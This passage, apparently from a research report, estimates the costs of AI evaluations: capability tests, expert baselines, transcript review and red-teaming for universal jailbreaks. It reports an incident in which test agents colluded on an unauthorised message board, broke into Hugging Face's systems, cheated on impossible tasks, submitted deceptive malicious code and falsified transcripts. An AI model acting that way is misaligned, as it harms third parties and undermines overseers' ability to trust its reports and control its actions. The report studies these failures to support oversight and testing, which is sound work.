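He therefore worked from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He marked two points on each curve, the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 1%.

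At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Models cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in spending.

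Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the ratio of model cost to human cost at each model's time horizon has not risen. It added that time horizons grow almost as fast when spending is capped.

Dividing Ord's hourly cost by a fixed human wage gives Redwood's ratio, because human cost is the wage multiplied by the length of the task. At a wage of $120 an hour, o3's hourly cost of $350 gives a ratio of 2.9, and GPT-5's $120 gives a ratio of 1. If hourly costs at the horizon were rising faster than wages, the ratio would rise too. The two sides therefore disagree about the data, specifically which models to include, what prices to assume and where on each curve to measure.

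Ord's evidence that each generation of models costs more per hour than the last is much weaker than his evidence that an individual model becomes expensive near its limit. He compared a handful of models and did not plot hourly cost against release date, which he lists as future work. His figures do not show a steady rise over time. GPT-5 came out after o3 and handled longer tasks, yet cost about a third as much per hour near its limit. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a year apart and had the same lowest cost. Ord also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models, which produced his highest figures, might be several times too high because METR had estimated them from the price of o1.

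Researchers can cap spending to estimate how far models would have progressed if nobody had been willing to pay more. METR distinguishes the score at a fixed expenditure, which this method measures, from the expenditure needed for a fixed score. If extra spending were driving most of the growth in time horizons, a cap would flatten the trend. The effect can vary by task. Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant halved the rate of progress on science questions but had much less effect in mathematics and software repair.

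Comparisons with human cost also depend on how hard the work is. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for two agents, though people might still need to check the agents' work. On harder problems, METR describes a pattern in which agents do better than people at low levels of spending but worse at high levels. It has tested this on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each. METR put the human cost of each 1% improvement at about $2,500, a figure it considers very uncertain.

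Employers need the ratio to decide whether to use agents instead of people, but testers can't tell from it whether their costs will grow. Even if Redwood is right and the ratio stays flat, the cost of a run rises in proportion to the length of the task. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240 and a 16-hour task costs $1,920. A thousand runs of the longer task would cost $1.92 million, compared with $240,000 for the shorter one.

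### How long a high cost lasts

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. It points out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available at its release, so the analysis leaves out the cheaper models that later match them. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

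Epoch AI attributes such falls to better hardware, more efficient software, more concise reasoning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It estimates very roughly that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later. But the decline might slow, because models below a certain size may never make good general agents. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so benchmark-based measurements could overstate the fall.

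A developer deciding whether to release its newest model usually cannot wait for inference prices to fall, as a customer can. By the time last year's abilities are cheap, the developer has a new model that works on longer tasks, so it is always testing new abilities while they are still expensive.

### A worked example over two years

Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 runs on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a capability test of about the same size, with six runs for each task. At a hypothetical price of $10 a run, the computing would cost the developer $10,000.

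The cost of repeating a test after two years depends on which model the developer runs it on. If the developer uses the cheapest model that matches the original model's ability each year, the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost stays the same if the developer uses its newest model each time and token use and price don't change.

The developer could also lengthen the tasks to keep up with the newest model's time horizon. METR has compared recent results with two trends, an older one in which horizons double every seven months and a newer one in which they double every four. At those rates, the two-hour tasks grow to about 22 or 128 hours. The table assumes that token use grows in proportion to task length, which is close to what the UK AI Security Institute found, and that the newest model's token price stays the same.

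| Test | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same tasks, cheapest model of the original's ability | $10,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 | $100 to $400 |
| Same tasks, newest model | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tasks lengthened to match the newest model | $10,000 | $33,000 to $80,000 | $108,000 to $640,000 |

The lengthened test costs 11 to 64 times more after two years. That is within the range of 9 to 324 times implied by compounding Gundlach and colleagues' figures for record-holding models. To keep its bill at $10,000, the developer would need the newest model's token price to fall by about 70% a year on the slower trend and 88% on the faster one.

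If the developer spends no more than $10,000, it gets weaker evidence. After two years, that buys about 92 of the lengthened runs on the slower trend, or 15 on the faster one. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% with 1,000 runs, 3% with 92, and 18% with 15.

These figures exclude reviewers' time and the cost of creating longer tasks. Under both trends, the tasks become longer than 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

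### Which alignment claims become cheaper to support

Falling prices help most with claims about how models of modest ability handle short, fixed tasks. For example, a company might want to show that each new version of its customer-service model does not invent refund terms during a ten-minute conversation. It can keep the same test from year to year and choose a cheaper model each time. The results still apply only to the version tested, but repeating the test becomes cheaper.

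Part of that saving disappears if lower prices lead people to use the model more. Suppose the price of a run falls tenfold and customers keep spending the same amount, so they make ten times as many runs. To keep the number of failures from rising, the failure rate has to be ten times lower. Under the rule of three, showing this takes ten times as many test runs without a failure, each at a tenth of the old price. The computing cost of the test stays the same, but if people review every run, the labour cost rises tenfold.

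Falling prices can also undermine a safety case. A developer might argue that a model is safe because a harmful attempt would cost $10,000 and few attackers could pay that much. At the rates Epoch AI describes, a later model could cut that cost to between $100 and $400 within two years. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards or on evidence about the model's conduct.

The rising cost of running frontier models matters most for claims about what the newest model does during long, unsupervised work. A developer that wants to let an agent work alone for a week needs evidence from that agent in runs of similar length, so it can't save money by testing a cheaper model or a shorter task.

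## Human labour in agent tests: METR's long tasks and the reading of transcripts

The costs in the last two sections are mostly for computing, which tends to get cheaper. Agent tests also need people for two jobs that take more time as the tasks get longer. Experts, whose hourly rates don't fall with inference prices, do the tasks themselves to provide a baseline for a model's score, and reviewers read what the model did.

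### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizons that METR publishes depend on timed human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. They first timed people with relevant expertise, then compared models with them on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* divides the tasks into three sets, which cover small computer operations, harder software engineering, and research engineering in machine learning. A curve then relates a model's success to the time people needed:

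**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Only the ratio of t to h matters in this formula, so any error in the human times carries over to the horizon. If METR timed people who needed twice as long as a competent professional, a true horizon of four hours would be measured as eight hours. METR therefore needs people who already know the field. A newcomer to network security might spend most of a day learning the tools, and the recorded time would include that learning.

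The experts also need incentives to finish long tasks. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR puts little weight on its human participants' success rates because their incentives to do so were weak. The essay uses those rates to estimate a model's horizon, meaning the task length at which the model becomes less reliable than the people. It also appeared as *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a figure equal to more than 800,000 years. The horizon depends almost entirely on how hard METR's participants tried. By the essay's calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

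METR limits the human work by using a single reference point for each task, such as the time a person needs to reach a given score. In a review of possible measures, METR describes an alternative that compares a model's score with a full curve of human scores over time. This would give more information per model run, but the full curve can be much harder to measure than one point on it.

### Too few long tasks

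METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January and expected to change its methods again to keep up with the growth in capabilities. Even this set had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set as already "nearly saturated", so METR would have to design still longer tasks to measure stronger models.

The shortage of long tasks soon affected results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours.

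With so few tasks, one result can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a model's horizon were estimated from only five 16-hour tasks, with b equal to 1 as in the earlier example. The formula would give a horizon of about 11 hours if the model completed two of the tasks, and 24 hours if it completed three. This sensitivity helps explain METR's warning about values above 16 hours.

Testing to a stricter standard of reliability would also take more human work. A safety team may care more about what a model does 99% of the time than about what it can do half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

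METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, because a program can score them. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. A more realistic test therefore needs people both to do the task and to judge the result.

### What an expert baseline costs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, gives unusually clear figures for the cost of human baselines. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a small language model. The person or model being tested proposes experiments, and a fixed AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

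Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

Including computing, an expert run cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model. Most of the difference is wages, since the median expert worked for 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used. The experts also needed more than twice as much experimental computing as the model to reach the same result, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times as much.

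The table compares the main costs using these figures, on the assumption that the task builders earned the same wage as the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so six runs on each of the other seven make 42 runs.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Expert baselines | 24 runs at $9,123 | $219,000 |
| Building the tasks | 8 tasks at 30 hours each | $29,000 |
| Testing Opus 5.5 | 42 runs at $282 | $12,000 |

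For a single model, paying experts for the human baselines costs about 18 times as much as running the model. But the baselines are part of F, the fixed cost, because the same ones are used for every model. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models. If each had cost as much per run as Opus 5.5, the runs would have totalled about $270,000, slightly more than the experts cost.

Reusing the human baselines has limits. The experts worked with a particular coding agent, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing that agent can change the results, so a tester who wanted to use a better one might have to pay for new baselines. The comparison also becomes less informative once models are better than people at every level of spending, as Opus 5.5 already was on the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost. A cheaper option is to measure new models against older ones, and TasteVal uses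 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as additional reference points.

Most of the uncertainty in TasteVal's results comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating the model's runs would not help much. With an average of three experts per task, each new task costs about $31,000 in baselines and building time. Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many tasks, or 24 more, and cost about $740,000. The cost of the model's runs is easier to reduce. In early experiments, a small change in how the software reused earlier text cut the cost of running the model under test by a factor of about five without affecting its results.

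### How baselines grow with task length

At a fixed wage, the cost of a human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task. The table applies TasteVal's wage to a hypothetical set of 30 tasks, each done by three people.

| Length of each task | One person, one task | Three people, 30 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | $119 | $10,700 |
| 8 hours | $952 | $85,700 |
| 16 hours | $1,904 | $171,000 |
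| 40 hours | $4,760 | $428,000 |
| 160 hours | $19,040 | $1.7 million |

These estimates are low because people sometimes fail or give up. If only half of the attempts produce a usable time, the cost doubles. Recruiting is also harder for long tasks, since an expert with a job can more easily spare an evening for a one-hour task than four weeks for a 160-hour one.

If horizons double every four to seven months, the cost of each baseline doubles just as often for a tester who keeps up with the newest models. A tester with a fixed budget can cover fewer tasks. In wages alone, $100,000 pays for three people to work on each of 35 eight-hour tasks, but on only one 160-hour task.

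Alignment tests avoid part of this expense. A reviewer judging whether an agent deleted files without permission doesn't need to know how long the job would have taken a person. But someone still has to check that an honest agent could complete the task, because a model that cheats on an impossible task faced a different choice from one that cheats to save effort. As part of TasteVal's quality checks, a person first tried to exploit each task's scoring, then solved the task.

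### How long it takes to read a run

Reviewers rarely read everything because reading a transcript in full can cost hundreds of times more than producing it. As a rough estimate, a million tokens is about 750,000 words of ordinary English, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At $119 an hour, that costs about $6,000, while generating the same text costs $10 at the token price in the first section's example. Code and long tool outputs take longer to follow than prose.

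That example also allowed half an hour to review a run of 2 million tokens. A reviewer could read about 0.5% of the text in that time, so the quality of the evidence also depends on how well a person or program chose which parts to read.

A headline result can depend on the reading of transcripts. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lowest when those runs count as failures and highest when they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than two years of progress if horizons double every seven months.

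Six runs of each task in METR's suite would produce 1,368 transcripts. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 684 hours and cost about $81,000. A team that only wants to correct the score for cheating can avoid much of this work and expense by reading just the successful runs, because cheating can't inflate the score of a failed run. Studying the model's conduct requires reading the failed runs too, since an agent may break the rules and still not complete its task.

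Jaffe and Sherburn reduced the reading people had to do by having an AI auditor examine every run in TasteVal for cheating. People then checked each submission the auditor flagged. As with Docent on HAL, this exposes false alarms but not missed cases.

### A tool for finding the parts worth reading

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes why long agent runs are hard to review. The final score doesn't show abandoned plans or recoveries, and an expert may have to connect an action with an event hundreds of pages earlier to understand it. Testers also have fewer repeats of each run, which makes it harder to tell a habit from an accident. New models arrive more often, so there is less time to study each one.

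Transcripts are harder to review when agents work in parallel. Ten agents can produce ten times as much text as one in the same time. Reviewers also have to reconstruct how the agents influenced one another, for example by checking which agent wrote a file and which ones later opened it. Some tests now generate billions of tokens. At the reading speed assumed above, one billion tokens would take a full-time reader about 25 years.

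Pilditch and colleagues built Transect to help reviewers find the parts of a run that deserve attention. An analyst first describes the test and defines the kinds of activity to look for, with help from subject experts if necessary. The software then numbers the agent's outputs in order. Simple programs extract recorded facts, such as token use, messages from people and the launch of sub-agents (helpers to which the main agent delegates work). Language models label what the agent was doing at each point. The report shows all of this on one timeline, with links to the original transcript.

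Pilditch and colleagues analysed one run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. A person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read that much text.

The timeline showed a long opening period spent mostly on permissions and technical problems. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens that Transect assigned to an activity. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may rarely have formed any, or the method may have missed them because each output could have only one main label.

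Labelling each output only by its main activity is a serious problem for tests of conduct. An agent's output might be mostly ordinary programming, with one line that hides a mistake. If the tool labels the whole output as programming, the reviewer has no reason to open it.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed in about 82% of cases. But a model can repeat the same mistake five times, and Pilditch and colleagues say that checking accuracy would require labels collected independently from human experts. For a single run, that would cost about $7,000 if two experts spent three minutes on each of the 580 outputs.

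Transect was less successful at explaining how agents worked together. It found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, but could not determine why in 558 of them. The demonstration covered only one run and did not measure how much time the tool saved reviewers. It shows that the tool can direct people to interesting passages, but not how many important ones it misses.

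### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The largest published example of this kind of review followed an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The investigation found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which is direct evidence about their alignment.

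METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Experts might have found this flaw in advance by attempting each task.

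Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. They had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits, six days in total. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

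The investigators could not read all of this themselves. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, reading them would have taken about 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work, and cost $23 million. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, software could process all the transcripts, at that average length, in about ten minutes.

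| Material | Amount | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300 | AI agents, with people checking selected passages |
| Message-board entries | 1.2 million, forming over 70,000 messages and files | AI agents, with people checking selected messages |
| Other entries from the same storage area | About 18.8 million | Investigators and an OpenAI researcher, partly through a sample chosen by AI |
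| Reports written by the AI agents | Well over 1,000 pages | Investigators, through spot checks |

METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. At TasteVal's wage, three people working ten hours a day for six days would cost about $21,000. The investigators also worked away from OpenAI's offices, but even if all three had worked full time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their labour would have cost only $57,000, about a seventh of the computing bill. Computing cost more than labour because AI agents did most of the reading, whereas in TasteVal's comparison the experts cost more than the single model.

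Using agents for the analysis reduced labour costs but produced weaker evidence. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' reports were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR expects other errors remain, and believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found.

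Some mistakes affected judgements about the agents' conduct. Greenblatt's summary (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a representative example of the most severe cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. An analysis agent's write-up of that episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

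GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but that company would have had access to OpenAI's confidential records.

The records had gaps. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only falsifications that were obvious tests, but could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

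The investigators' agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent another incident, earlier misconduct during training and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have cooperated because their training had rewarded collaboration in some cases, but the investigators did not examine this explanation. They therefore described in detail what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but explained much less about how training produced that behaviour.

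According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Ten investigations as large as this one would use about $4 million in computing credits and require 180 person-days at the companies' offices. Finding out how training contributed to each incident would take more time and access.

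## Red-teaming hours: what it takes to find a failure in a model's safeguards

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block harmful answers, and close the accounts of suspicious users. In a safeguard red team, experts try to get past all of these at once, and the result is the number of hours they need to do it.

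A red team usually looks for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that an attacker can reuse for many harmful requests, rather than a single toxic reply. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) says his red team at the UK AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks that support harmful projects requiring many exchanges with the model. The answers also have to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

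The hours a team needs to find a failure indicate how much work a skilled attacker would face, and the tester has to pay for them. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal used for its experts, a 10-minute search costs $20 and a seven-hour search costs $833. The test therefore costs more as the safeguards improve, even if the model and its tasks stay the same.

These tests provide evidence about resistance to misuse rather than alignment. They show whether a hostile person can get harmful help from the whole system, including its classifiers, and a developer can improve that resistance without making the model better aligned. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's most robust safeguards up to that point, but also reports that the model went beyond its user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

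Like a team testing safeguards, a team looking for situations in which a model deceives its users must search for a rare failure among a vast number of possible inputs, and finding none doesn't show that none exists. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, probably makes the results of alignment searches harder to interpret, whereas a safeguard team can check a harmful answer against a marking scheme.

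### The AI Security Institute's figures

The best-known measurement comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two models released six months apart. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the Institute's red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gives the same figure for a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. In July, OpenAI gave no exact time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

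| Model | Kind of misuse | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model (2024 to 2025) | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Cyber | "Often developed within hours", in every round |

These figures do not form a trend, because the first two concern biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the last two concern hacking. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests but 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. To make a claim about all kinds of misuse, a developer therefore has to pay for a separate search in each area.

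The testers' access and skill also affect how long it takes to find a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let the Institute see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outside attacker would have none of this and would probably need longer. Davies, who calls hours "a pretty rough metric", says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. So if a better team still needs six hours, the safeguards may well have improved.

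Chance also affects these figures, because each appears to come from a single search. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one success after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between six and seven hours is therefore meaningless. Even the roughly 40-fold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is less certain than it looks, although the known jailbreak that worked on the first model failed on the second.

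The labour cost is also unclear. The Indian Express describes a session in which four of the Institute's experts attacked a chatbot together. If four people had spent six hours each on GPT-5.5, the search would have taken 24 expert-hours and cost about $2,900. That would still be a small sum, but it excludes the years the team has spent developing its skills and tools.

### What developers' programmes have taken

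Developers have run much larger searches. Before Anthropic opened its classifiers to the public in February 2025, it invited independent testers to attack a prototype. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and reported that nobody found one.

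The public test lasted a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Decoder (2025) reported that participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total before one passed all eight levels. That person had not used a universal jailbreak, but another team found one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the test had 339 participants and that four teams shared $55,000 in rewards.

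The rewards come to less than $15 per hour of work. At TasteVal's wage, 3,700 hours would have cost about $440,000, eight times what Anthropic paid. A bounty is cheap for the developer because most participants earn nothing. The developer also has little control over who takes part, and an hour of work by an amateur is weaker evidence than one by a specialist.

By 2026, automated searches had become a large part of red-teaming. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million, enough to pay an expert for 8,800 hours.

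OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month. It says it addressed all their findings before launch, but its account of the testing omits their team sizes, hours and fees. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately and expects further work to find jailbreaks similar to those it has already reported.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated search. The figure counts only the computing used to run Astra, not the models attacking it, and OpenAI says that its newer automated attackers find more with the same computing. The 70% drop in reported hours therefore does not mean that the effort fell by 70%.

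### Finding one jailbreak and showing there is none

A search for a jailbreak can stop at the first success, because one success proves that a jailbreak exists. If a team finds nothing, that shows only that jailbreaks are hard to find for people with the team's skill, access and time.

The rule of three from the section on agent tests also works for hours. If an expert needs m hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability of finding nothing in t hours is:

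**chance of finding nothing = e^(−t / m)**

This falls to 5% when t is about 3m. A team therefore needs about 300 hours without a success to claim with 95% confidence that a search takes at least 100 hours on average. The table gives the cost of such claims at $119 an hour, and the chance that a 40-hour test would find a jailbreak.

| Average time to find a jailbreak | Hours without success needed to show it takes at least this long | Cost of those hours | Chance that 40 hours finds one |
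|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | $60 | Nearly 100% |
| 7 hours | 21 | $2,500 | 99.7% |
| 40 hours | 120 | $14,300 | 63% |
| 100 hours | 300 | $35,700 | 33% |
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | $357,000 | 4% |

By this rule, the 3,000 fruitless hours spent on Anthropic's prototype support a claim that testers of similar skill would need about 1,000 hours on average to find a failure. The formula is a simplification, because a team may try its best ideas first or become faster as it learns how the safeguards work. Participants who don't share their results also repeat one another's failed attempts, so the 183 people may have tried fewer different attacks than the 3,000-hour total suggests.

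The cost also depends on how many people will attack the model. Suppose 1,000 attackers spend ten hours each. For a 95% chance that all of them fail, finding a successful attack would have to take about 195,000 hours on average. Showing this in advance would take about 585,000 hours of red-teaming without a success and cost $70 million. Doubling the number of attackers would double the cost of the evidence.

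FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, compared four models by the money needed to find a jailbreak. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), it describes running 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each model. An attack counted as a success only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

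| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The first two figures are measurements, while the last two are only lower bounds, since FAR.AI stopped without finding anything. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, so its result is weak evidence about attacks that use new ones. The Institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before the launch, though they had better access and tested it before OpenAI's final fixes. Someone who saw only FAR.AI's result could easily have concluded that the model had no universal jailbreaks.

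The results for Astra were similarly split. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies without making the model much less capable. Previously known attacks also failed. Rerunning them is cheap and shows whether earlier fixes still hold, but it was OpenAI's own open-ended search for new techniques that found further jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). OpenAI's staff could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the private testers had more limited access.

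### What rising hours mean for a fixed test

The longer searches are arguably good news. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government describes the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts. Each extra hour also gives the developer more chances to notice an attacker and close the account.

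Safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. OpenAI assumes that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse while governments and companies prepare for it. A developer relying on this delay only needs to show that attacks take long enough, which is much cheaper than showing that 1,000 attackers would all fail.

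Developers also seem able to get this improvement by spending more on safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A developer can't count on a more capable model being harder to misuse, so it has to pay for better safeguards and then for longer tests of them.

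A fixed testing window becomes less informative as safeguards improve. A 40-hour test almost always finds a jailbreak if the average search takes seven hours. It misses one about two thirds of the time if the average is 100 hours, and 96% of the time if it is 1,000. A clean result could therefore come from either of the stronger safeguards, and it supports only the claim that the average search takes at least about 13 hours. If a developer keeps the window at 40 hours from one model to the next, its reports may change from "jailbreak found" to "none found" even though anyone willing to work for a few weeks could still break the safeguards.

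Claiming stronger safeguards with the same confidence requires proportionally longer testing. Another 40-fold improvement would raise the average time to find a failure from seven hours to 280. Supporting that claim would take 840 hours of searching without a success and cost about $100,000 in wages. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but the work would take one expert 21 weeks. Five experts could finish in just over four weeks if the developer could find that many with the right skills and they divided the search well.

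Fixing a jailbreak adds to the testing time, because hours spent on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but the Institute couldn't check the final setup because the version it received was misconfigured. To claim that the released version takes 100 hours to jailbreak, a developer needs about 300 hours of testing after the last fix in which no jailbreak is found. One expert would need seven and a half weeks to do this before launch.

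## Alignment assessments before release, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how it tends to behave as well as what it can do, and describes the tests and findings in a long document called a system card. The behavioral tests produce alignment evidence directly, so their cost does not have to be estimated from the price of capability tests.

### The effort behind one assessment

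Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, reports that the alignment assessment took "hundreds of hours of expert time". Anthropic generated "tens or hundreds of thousands" of test transcripts, and its staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves.

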